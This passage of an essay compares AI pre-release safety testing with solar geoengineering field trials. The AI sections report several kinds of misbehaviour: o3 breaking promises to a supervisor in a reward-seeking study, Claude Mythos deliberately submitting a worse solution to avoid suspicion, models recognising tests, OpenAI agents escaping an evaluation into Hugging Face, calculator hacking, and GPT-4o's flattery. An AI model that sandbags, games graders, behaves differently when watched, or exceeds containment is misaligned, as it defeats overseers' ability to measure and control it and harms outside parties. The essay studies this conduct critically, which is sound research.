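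Forecasters can also extrapolate from one generation of models to the next. The institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the older estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8, and the newer one by a factor of 5.9. Newer models have since exceeded the institute's earlier projections. Such trends are good evidence that the next model will be better at hacking, but they don't reliably show which defences it will defeat.

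Developers also cannot avoid the problem by leaving hacking out of training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

Testers found the new ability before the public had the models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level, which covers models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch. But OpenAI had trained both models by then, and the safety of such a test depends on keeping the model contained. Containment can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging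 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Crowded sulfate droplets are as hard to study in advance as a frontier AI system, but researchers could not contain a dense cloud of them while examining it.

### Tendencies that grow during training

More training can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers, may teach a model to aim for the grader's approval even when this differs from what its developer wants. This behavior, which researchers call reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

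*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is influenced more by what it believes its grader rewards or by what it believes its developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. Any difference in the copies' behavior must come from the documents, and its direction shows whether the grader or the leadership has more influence.

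Højmark and colleagues applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless questions about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which they included as a control. The influence of the other three relative to one another changed comparatively little.

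The evidence comes mainly from one training run, and the growth was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks. Safety training might also have reduced the tendency in any model that OpenAI released. But a tester who examined only the early version would have concluded that the grader made little difference. A small or half-trained model can therefore be a poor guide to the finished one, even when the tester measures the right thing.

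### Failures too rare for a test to find

If testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. This is because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.003. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly 3,000 failures in a million conversations. To rule out a rate of one in ten million with the same confidence, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

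Counting unsafe answers wastes information because it treats every safe answer alike. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a question it refuses once may draw a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two questions may both draw refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

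Their forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test question. Testers can ask the question many times and count the bad answers. More cheaply, they can calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the fraction of questions that score at least ψ.
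4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory explains the straight line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. For many distributions, the extreme values follow a simple pattern regardless of the shape of the rest.

In a made-up example, a developer tests 1,000 questions and estimates each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful answer. One question in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the exponent will reach about −2.7 at 10,000 questions and −1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then draw a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with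 once in 10,000 for the worst question in the test.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against much larger sets of questions. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tested. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Many of the misses concerned tiny probabilities, where a large ratio makes little practical difference. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the method based on the extremes,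 and forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake.

They also forecast harm that many unlikely answers cause together. If the questions have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. In the experiments, too, the combined risk was sometimes high even though every question had a low probability of a harmful answer.

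The method has been less thoroughly tested at predicting whether a model will give dangerous instructions in any wording, which is what developers care about most. For efficiency, most of the experiments tracked the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. They expect the method to work for larger extrapolations, but checking that would require generating millions or billions of questions.

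They also assumed that the questions after release would resemble those in the test. But people who want dangerous information change their questions when the first ones fail, and new users bring new tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), shows that even innocent rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

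Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure that probability with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from this version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas counting harmful answers in 500 samples from the original model would probably find none. Their test of 313 harmful requests shows why such measurements are needed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, complied with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times.

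Testers can put the same question to the same AI model ten thousand times from an identical start. Climate scientists cannot repeat an experiment this way, because they have only one Earth and its weather never returns to the same state. AI developers can therefore reduce much of the uncertainty about rare failures by spending more on computing to run more tests. A larger sample of the old questions would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar ones, because it would not include them.

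### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Test questions are usually harder, odder or more hostile than what people ask in practice, so they distort estimates of how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour across these replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

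They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the release. The usual alternative at OpenAI is a set of difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. Where the true rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. That comparison covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material, because the difficult prompts test nothing else. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right 84% of the time.

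The forecast rates also followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation by knowing which ones are common. A fairer test is whether replay beats the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. Overall, replay did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which is about what chance would give. Among the kinds whose rates changed by at least half, it did better for 8 of 11. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

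The worst error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replay and the software that served real users. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The problem is therefore probably fixable, but a developer who relied on the forecast would have badly underestimated the misbehaviour. The researchers also applied replay retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that it would have revealed the problem before release.

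People outside OpenAI can do a weaker version of this. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Agents are harder to replay because they can edit files, run programs and send requests over a network, and what they do next depends on what comes back. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Robock and colleagues described the same problem for solar geoengineering, but AI developers can partly avoid it by having another model imitate the outside world. Williams and colleagues gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a GPT-5.4-based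 judge to tell real sessions of OpenAI staff from imitated ones. The judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the extra material.

Even a perfect replay can reveal only the failures that the old conversations provoke, so it will usually miss very rare ones. The old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both limits. An SAI planner who relies on data from the Pinatubo eruption has much the same difficulty.

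### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Solar geoengineering experiments do not have this problem, because droplets in a plume grow the same way whether or not a research aircraft is following them. A small plume may still be a poor guide to a large one.

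Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of tests and of real conversations, and asked it to identify which were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. Often the format made a test recognisable, for example an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning it writes before answering for signs that it was thinking about graders or oversight. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of traditional tests of whether a model would scheme or cheat, and in 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, the rate on every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

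If a model can distinguish tests from real use, testing can greatly underestimate how often it will misbehave after release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.01% of trials. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, users will see misbehaviour in 0.95% of conversations, or 95 times as often. Running more trials would make the testers more confident in the 0.01% figure without bringing it closer to the rate that users see.

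It is less clear how often real models behave like this. The GPT-5.2 figures show that the model could recognise tests and often reasoned about graders, but they do not prove that it changed its answers in every such case. There are, however, documented examples of models adjusting their behaviour for an audience. Højmark and colleagues describe one from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

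Reward-seeking makes the problem worse, because a model that aims for a grader's approval has a reason to behave well exactly when it detects a grader. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised tests *of reward-seeking* and sided with the user because they expected the tester to reward that. The researchers therefore put the grader's preferences into invented training documents rather than the test itself, so that the model would absorb them as background knowledge. This meant that they tested altered copies of the model rather than the model people would use.

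The most practical way so far to keep a model from recognising a test is to remove the obvious clues, as replaying recorded conversations does. This works best for ordinary conversation. The dangers that most need realistic tests are the hardest to test this way, because recorded conversations rarely include situations in which they could arise. For example, testing whether a model would help to seize control of a data centre requires a scenario in which it could do so.

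### Many agents and many users

Most safety tests examine one model talking to one user, but a team of agents can behave badly even if each agent behaves well on its own. Companies increasingly deploy agents in teams, and agents that work for different people interact through shared calendars, markets and software projects.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With 28 cases among 100 patients, treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and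 sending everyone else home at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. But teams did not consistently become more dangerous as models improved. On a second task, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would do on one task by testing a single agent, or even by testing a team on the other task.

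On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team across the models. Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in human bystanders. Each agent in a team looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data to see whether it missed patients. When agents in teams did notice missed cases, they were less likely to fix them. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help.

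Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 researchers an agent each and a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. Agents that could not message one another achieved 7%.

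Larger groups were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, so the larger groups had fewer active agents in total (about 1.6 on average, compared with 2.6). The jobs and budgets differed between group sizes, which may account for some of the change.

The problems and their fixes depended on the setting. Messages helped when the agents shared a computing budget. But in a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent and urgent cases had to displace routine ones, Opus 5 agents successfully booked 81% of urgent patients without messages and about 70% with them. Clear instructions to book the patient the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the messaging agents' rate to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent booking for everyone. MacMynowski and colleagues could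 use a climate model to relate a short test of solar geoengineering to the long-term response, but nothing comparable yet relates the behaviour of one agent to that of a group.

A more basic problem is that tests of single agents cannot show whether many agents will make the same choice at once. Suppose that ten agents must each choose one of two services, and that each picks either service half the time. If they choose independently, about five will go to each service. If they all react to the same piece of information, all ten may overload one service and leave the other idle. In both cases, testing any single agent would show only that it picks each service half the time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with groups of nine, in which the agents within a group received either the same number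 or different ones. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the group results differed markedly. This matters for frontier AI because millions of people may use copies of one model, which are likely to react to the same news in similar ways.

Sulfate droplets also behave differently when many are close together, but they follow the same physical laws everywhere, and researchers know roughly what kind of interaction to look for. AI agents, by contrast, interact through language, money and software, in settings that their users keep changing.

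Developers can test teams of agents before release, and the experiments above show that such tests find real faults. Paliskara and colleagues ran as many as 52 agents in one simulated clinic. But no developer can reproduce all the conditions of a release, which include rival companies' agents, instructions from strangers, and users who adapt to the model over months. Replayed conversations cannot show how users will adapt, because the people in them were responding to an older model. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model after users found that it flattered them. Better tests might have caught the flattery, but developers can learn how months of it affect people's beliefs and decisions only from people who have used the model for that long.

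## When does an experiment become deployment?

OpenAI learned how its flattering GPT-4o update affected people by releasing it. MacMynowski and colleagues would learn how the climate responds to SAI by cooling the planet for ten years. Whether to call either of these an experiment is partly a matter of definition, but the label matters because funders and regulators usually treat research more leniently than use. Anyone who wants to go ahead therefore has a reason to call it research.

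Governments might also exploit the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, paid for three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties negotiating over SAI. None of the three groups agreed on a framework. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), the players representing states used that ambiguity to protect their own experiments.

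### Small experiments outdoors

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) won funding in 2010. Its team planned to spray a small amount of water, which posed no chemical danger, from a hose held up by a balloon at 1 km. This was a scaled-down trial of a system for delivering particles to the stratosphere. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, led the opposition, with support from Friends of the Earth. The project's leader then cancelled the test. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* attributes this to the discovery that two of the researchers held a patent on related technology, rather than to the campaign. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, describe the reasons as complex and still debated, and include wider concerns about governance and public engagement among them.

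Harvard researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) in 2014. A balloon with propellers would release material and then fly back through the plume to measure it. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) put the release at less than 1 kg of sulfur and less than 100 kg of water. The later plan called for a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less than a typical plane flight emits. Keith promised to go ahead only with substantial public funding, formal approval and an independent risk assessment, according to Harvard's engineering school.

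In 2021 the SCoPEx team planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test its balloon without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and the flight never took place. SRM360 reports that the Swedish government cancelled it, but Talati (2025) writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that the researchers called it off because of Saami opposition and the recommendations of an independent advisory committee, on which she sat. The project ended in March 2024 without a release.

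A month later, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The team wanted to test its sprayers and study how the particles spread, as a step towards brightening clouds over the sea. It planned to use less than 100 tons of salt a year. The organisers had made sure the work was legal, but city officials and residents did not learn its full scope until after it started. Some residents and activists objected, and the city council stopped the experiment in June, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

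Talati concludes that researchers need to involve the public early and openly. The Alameda case supports this conclusion, but SCoPEx failed even though it had an advisory committee and published its plans. She replies that Harvard set up the committee too late, five years after the proposal. Two cases are too few to show whether earlier consultation would have saved SCoPEx or merely given its opponents more time.

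ARIA has gone furthest in trying to learn from these failures. Its £56.8 million programme funds 22 projects, five of which include outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* sets out the rules: no toxic releases, and effects that either disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. The five experiments are:

- In northern Canada, researchers pump seawater onto Arctic ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens the ice. They start with 0.1 square kilometres and may expand to 1 square kilometre if local communities agree.
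- Over the Great Barrier Reef, two or three ships will spray seawater towards clouds in areas of up to 10 km by 10 km, according to SRM360's *ARIA-funded Outdoor Experiments*.
- In Britain, a team may release bursts of seawater spray lasting 5 to 10 minutes, but not before 2028.
- Also in Britain, small drones may electrically charge a patch of fog the size of a football field in winter 2027.
- A glider will carry milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container, expose the dust to the conditions there and bring all of it back.

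The Arctic experiment began in January 2026. According to ARIA (2026), the communities concerned had given their free, prior and informed consent. ARIA (2025) records that its chief executive approved the money on conditions that included an independent legal check. In April, Symes (2026) reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that the reef work was continuing and that the other three teams were still looking for sites. Only the two teams that already had local relationships have moved ahead with their experiments. Prominent scientists have criticized ARIA, but it has not yet had to win consent for a release into the stratosphere, because none of its five experiments involves one.

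### Where to draw the line

The weight of the material released is easy to measure but a poor guide to its effect. Keith and colleagues describe an experiment that would use 30 grams of a chemical to thin high clouds over 100 square kilometres. The Alameda team could have sprayed tons of salt just to see how it drifted.

Reflective's proposed release of 25,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide is a harder case. Its cooling would be too small to detect, but it would require converted wide-body aircraft, dedicated ground facilities and months of daily flights. Reflective acknowledges that a decision to proceed would probably mean that somebody was seriously considering deployment. The test would mainly create a crew and an organisation that knew how to release sulfur dioxide from aircraft. The fleet itself would be too small for deployment. If it delivered 250 tonnes a day all year, it would carry about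 90,000 tonnes, and cooling by half a degree would take roughly 30 to 80 times as much.

A limit on physical effect gets closer to what people fear. Keith and colleagues measure the effect by multiplying the change in the energy balance by the area and the time:

- SCoPEx: 0.1 watts per square metre × 10 square kilometres × 4 weeks = 2.4 × 10¹² joules
- A global test of the climate's response: 0.5 watts per square metre × the whole Earth × 10 years = 8 × 10²² joules

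The global test is about 33 billion times larger. Natural variation in how much sunlight the Earth reflects is about 3 × 10²² joules on the same scale. A regulator could set a limit almost anywhere between the two experiments and still separate them.

But such a limit would allow the start of a real deployment. Suppose a government planned to cool the planet for fifty years and injected 200,000 tonnes in the first year. Given Reflective's estimates of cooling efficacy, even a sustained programme of that size would cool the planet by only 0.01 to 0.03 °C, which natural variation would hide.

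The global total can also hide a strong local effect. Keith and colleagues include a large ocean trial in which ships would brighten clouds for four periods of four weeks, with a peak local effect of 50 to 100 watts per square metre. If the effect stayed at 50 watts throughout, the sea beneath would lose about three times as much energy per square metre as it would in the whole ten-year global test. The true ratio is smaller because the average effect would be well below the peak, but a global average would still be a poor measure of the effect on a fishing community under those clouds.

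ARIA limits duration instead. Its 24-hour rule excludes anything that builds up. It also excludes the experiment that Reflective considers most urgent, a ten-tonne plume of sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and would need to be tracked for weeks. Arctic ice thickened by flooding also lasts longer than a day. In an earlier trial, over the winter of 2024–25, flooded ice was up to 32 cm thicker than untreated ice by the end of the season, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026). Such an experiment can qualify only as "fully reversible", which leaves far more room for judgement than a limit in hours.

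Intent seems the most natural criterion, because people experiment to learn and deploy to get a result. O'Loughlin and Visioni take this approach, counting an activity as a small-scale field experiment only if its main aim is to reduce specific uncertainties in climate models. They class flying an aircraft to see how high it can go as a feasibility test. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since a trial of a spray nozzle tests equipment, but modellers will need to know if the nozzle cannot make droplets of the right size.

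Make Sunsets, a small company, releases balloons containing small amounts of sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them. By intent this is deployment, although its effect on the climate is negligible. Scientists learned a good deal about brightening clouds from E-PEACE, a 2011 experiment off California, but its team never described it as solar geoengineering. A rule based on declared intent would not have covered E-PEACE, and would have given later teams a reason not to state their aims. Keith and colleagues warn researchers against hiding an experiment's purpose behind a different purpose.

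At full scale, intent no longer distinguishes an experiment from deployment. MacMynowski and colleagues suggest that researchers could add a test signal as deployment gradually begins, by making the injections rise and fall around a growing average. The same flights would then be both a measurement and a deployment.

Experiments also differ in whom they expose. A crew breathing sulfur dioxide has agreed to the risk, and a town near a sprayer can be asked, but nobody can ask everyone whose rain might change. Keith and colleagues place the important boundary here, although they define it by whether a test aims to produce a detectable climate response. They say such a test may not differ meaningfully from gradual deployment, and that the decision to run one should be political and international rather than left to research managers. This seems ethically right, but it does not explain the opposition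 to the Kiruna flight, which would have exposed nobody to anything. Some governance experts quoted by SRM360 think opponents object to the symbolism of moving experiments outdoors, which makes the prospect of geoengineering more real.

*Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) sorts fourteen plausible experiments, six of them on SAI, by what would have to happen before they could proceed, instead of dividing them into small and large. Near-phase experiments are possible with existing technology and under existing rules. Intermediate-phase experiments are technically possible but would probably cross a regulatory threshold. Distant-phase experiments would need a comprehensive review and new institutions. The intermediate group is the useful addition because it contains experiments of high scientific value whose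 governance is still underdeveloped.

One weakness of the scheme is that it depends on laws, which differ between countries and change over time. The same release could be near-phase in one country and intermediate in another, and a government could move an experiment into the near phase by relaxing a rule. Redmond Roche and colleagues, who concentrate on EU law, offer a good guide to when a regulator needs to act, but people downwind would still want to know the dose.

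### Previews and live tests on AI users

AI companies have blurred the line between experiment and deployment more than any climate scientist has. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI presented the launch as research, but its size, duration and exposure made it a deployment, and one of the fastest ever for a consumer product.

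Companies also run tests on products already in use. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions and compares what they do. The best-known controversy over such a test predates chatbots. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that Facebook had reduced the number of positive or negative posts shown to 689,003 users for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, a change of about 0.1%. Many people were furious that Facebook had experimented on users without asking them.

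Facebook would probably have met less anger if it had changed the feed for everyone without measuring anything. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often disapproved of a test comparing two policies even when they thought it acceptable to impose either one, untested, on everyone. Solar geoengineering researchers may face some of the same aversion. It is a bad guide for regulators, because following it would penalise people for measuring the effects of what they do.

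Live tests can also miss harms. Before releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, OpenAI tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. A short test that measures approval is badly suited to detecting flattery, because users like it quickly and the harm takes longer to appear. MacMynowski and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the monsoon, although there a brief test exaggerates a harm rather than concealing it.

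The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For many systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, a developer who runs such a test generally needs participants' informed consent and must let them withdraw. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more. These conditions combine duration, reversibility and exposure, much as ARIA does. But a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk class, so its developer can run an A/B test on millions of people without meeting them.

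Even a test with no users can affect outsiders. The July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems was an experiment by intent, duration and planned exposure, yet it had victims who had never agreed to take part. A scientist who releases ten tonnes of sulfur dioxide can calculate beforehand roughly where the plume will go and how small its effect will be, but the developer of a capable agent cannot make an equivalent calculation. For such an agent, the answer to "who is exposed?" therefore has to include everyone it could reach if containment failed.

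### The slippery slope

Many opponents of small experiments accept that the experiments are physically harmless. They object to what might follow. Their argument has three premises:

1. Research creates people and organisations with an interest in the technology.
2. Those people and organisations will press for its use.
3. Governments will find the pressure hard to resist, even if the evidence for using the technology is poor.

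If all three hold, a harmless experiment makes a harmful deployment more likely.

Some evidence supports the first two premises. The SPICE patent gave researchers a possible stake in the hose, and Talati reports that Stardust Solutions, which hopes to sell its product to governments, has started lobbying in Washington. ARIA tries to make the first premise less likely to hold by requiring its teams to publish all their data and license any patents free for research.

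The third premise looks weakest for SAI. Opponents and public bodies have helped stop three small experiments that posed almost no physical danger, which would be unlikely on a slippery slope. But these cancellations are weaker evidence of resistance than they appear, because public experiments are the easiest to stop. Talati warns that if open research cannot succeed, it will move to companies or armed forces, where nobody outside can object.

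The slippery-slope argument applies much better to frontier AI than to solar geoengineering. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and became one of the world's largest AI businesses, with investors and customers who expect new models. This does not prove that releasing the models was a mistake, because people may also press for a technology because it is useful. The step from experiment to deployment is also shorter for AI. A ten-tonne plume cannot cool the planet, but the model a developer tests is usually the one it intends to sell, and by then it has already paid for the training.

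In the letter quoted by O'Loughlin and Visioni, Pierrehumbert and Mann raise a version of this concern that does not depend on the researchers' interests. They worry that small trials may develop technology that somebody else uses on a large scale. The strength of this concern depends on the trial. The SPICE hose was delivery equipment, and so are Reflective's converted aircraft. A trial that exposes a few milligrams of chalk and brings it back gives a reckless government almost no technology it could use.

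Supporters of experiments reply that research can also rule a technology out. Ocean iron fertilisation, the idea of feeding plankton iron so that they carry carbon into the deep sea, is a partial precedent. *Reviews and syntheses: Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (Yoon et al., 2018) reviewed thirteen experiments since 1990 and found that the plankton bloomed but much less carbon sank than people had hoped. No country then fertilised the ocean at scale. In 2012, though, a private venture dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate off western Canada, which is close to what Pierrehumbert and Mann fear.

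Reflective says it would reconsider its 25,000-tonne test if the ten-tonne one showed that models had overestimated how well sulfate works. It also says its scientific advisers consider negative results extremely valuable and insist that an experiment is not a commitment to deploy. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presents 45 research activities as a way to decide whether to use SAI responsibly or rule it out. The intention may be sincere, but a disappointing result for sulfate would not necessarily rule out SAI. Researchers are already studying limestone, dolomite and corundum as alternatives, so a programme can be ready to reject any particular design and still never reject SAI itself.

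The other reply is that if people refuse to test, somebody will still make the decision, but using untested models. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, argues that people should weigh the risks of research against those of the 2.8 °C or more of warming that current policies lead to. The reply is persuasive for droplet size but much less so for the monsoon, because small releases cannot replace models of it. It is stronger for AI, because a developer that declines to test a finished model can only extrapolate from weaker ones.

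These replies have not ended the dispute. According to the Salata Institute (2024), the US environmental community is divided over whether to regulate small trials tightly or ban them, and even supporters of limited trials tend to want strict conditions.

### Conditions for experimenting on society

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that the line between experiment and deployment matters less than people think. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to know its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology into society is then an experiment, whether its promoters call it a test, a preview, a launch or a deployment.

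Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from the ethics of medical research. Several concern avoiding harm. Experimenters should have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and they should monitor the risks, contain them as far as they reasonably can, increase the scale deliberately and be willing to stop. They should also have good reason to expect a social benefit and be clear about who is responsible for what. Other conditions concern fairness, including extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm. Individual consent is impractical for a whole society, so he asks that people be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it.

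Here is how some of these conditions apply to the largest experiment proposed for each technology. Van de Poel did not assess these cases, so the judgements are inferences from the evidence above.

| Condition | Ten-year global test of SAI | Public release of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Met for the climate's response, once smaller tests have settled what they can | Met for long-term effects on users, but not for faults that a replay or a team test would reveal |
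| Risks contained | Impossible | Partly possible if the developer keeps the model on its own servers |
| People informed and able to influence the test | Possible only through governments | Users know that they are using AI, but seldom which test they are in |
| People able to withdraw | Impossible | Possible for many users, but not for everyone affected |
| Vulnerable people protected | Difficult, because poor farmers depend most on the rain | Possible for some groups, such as children, if the developer can identify them |

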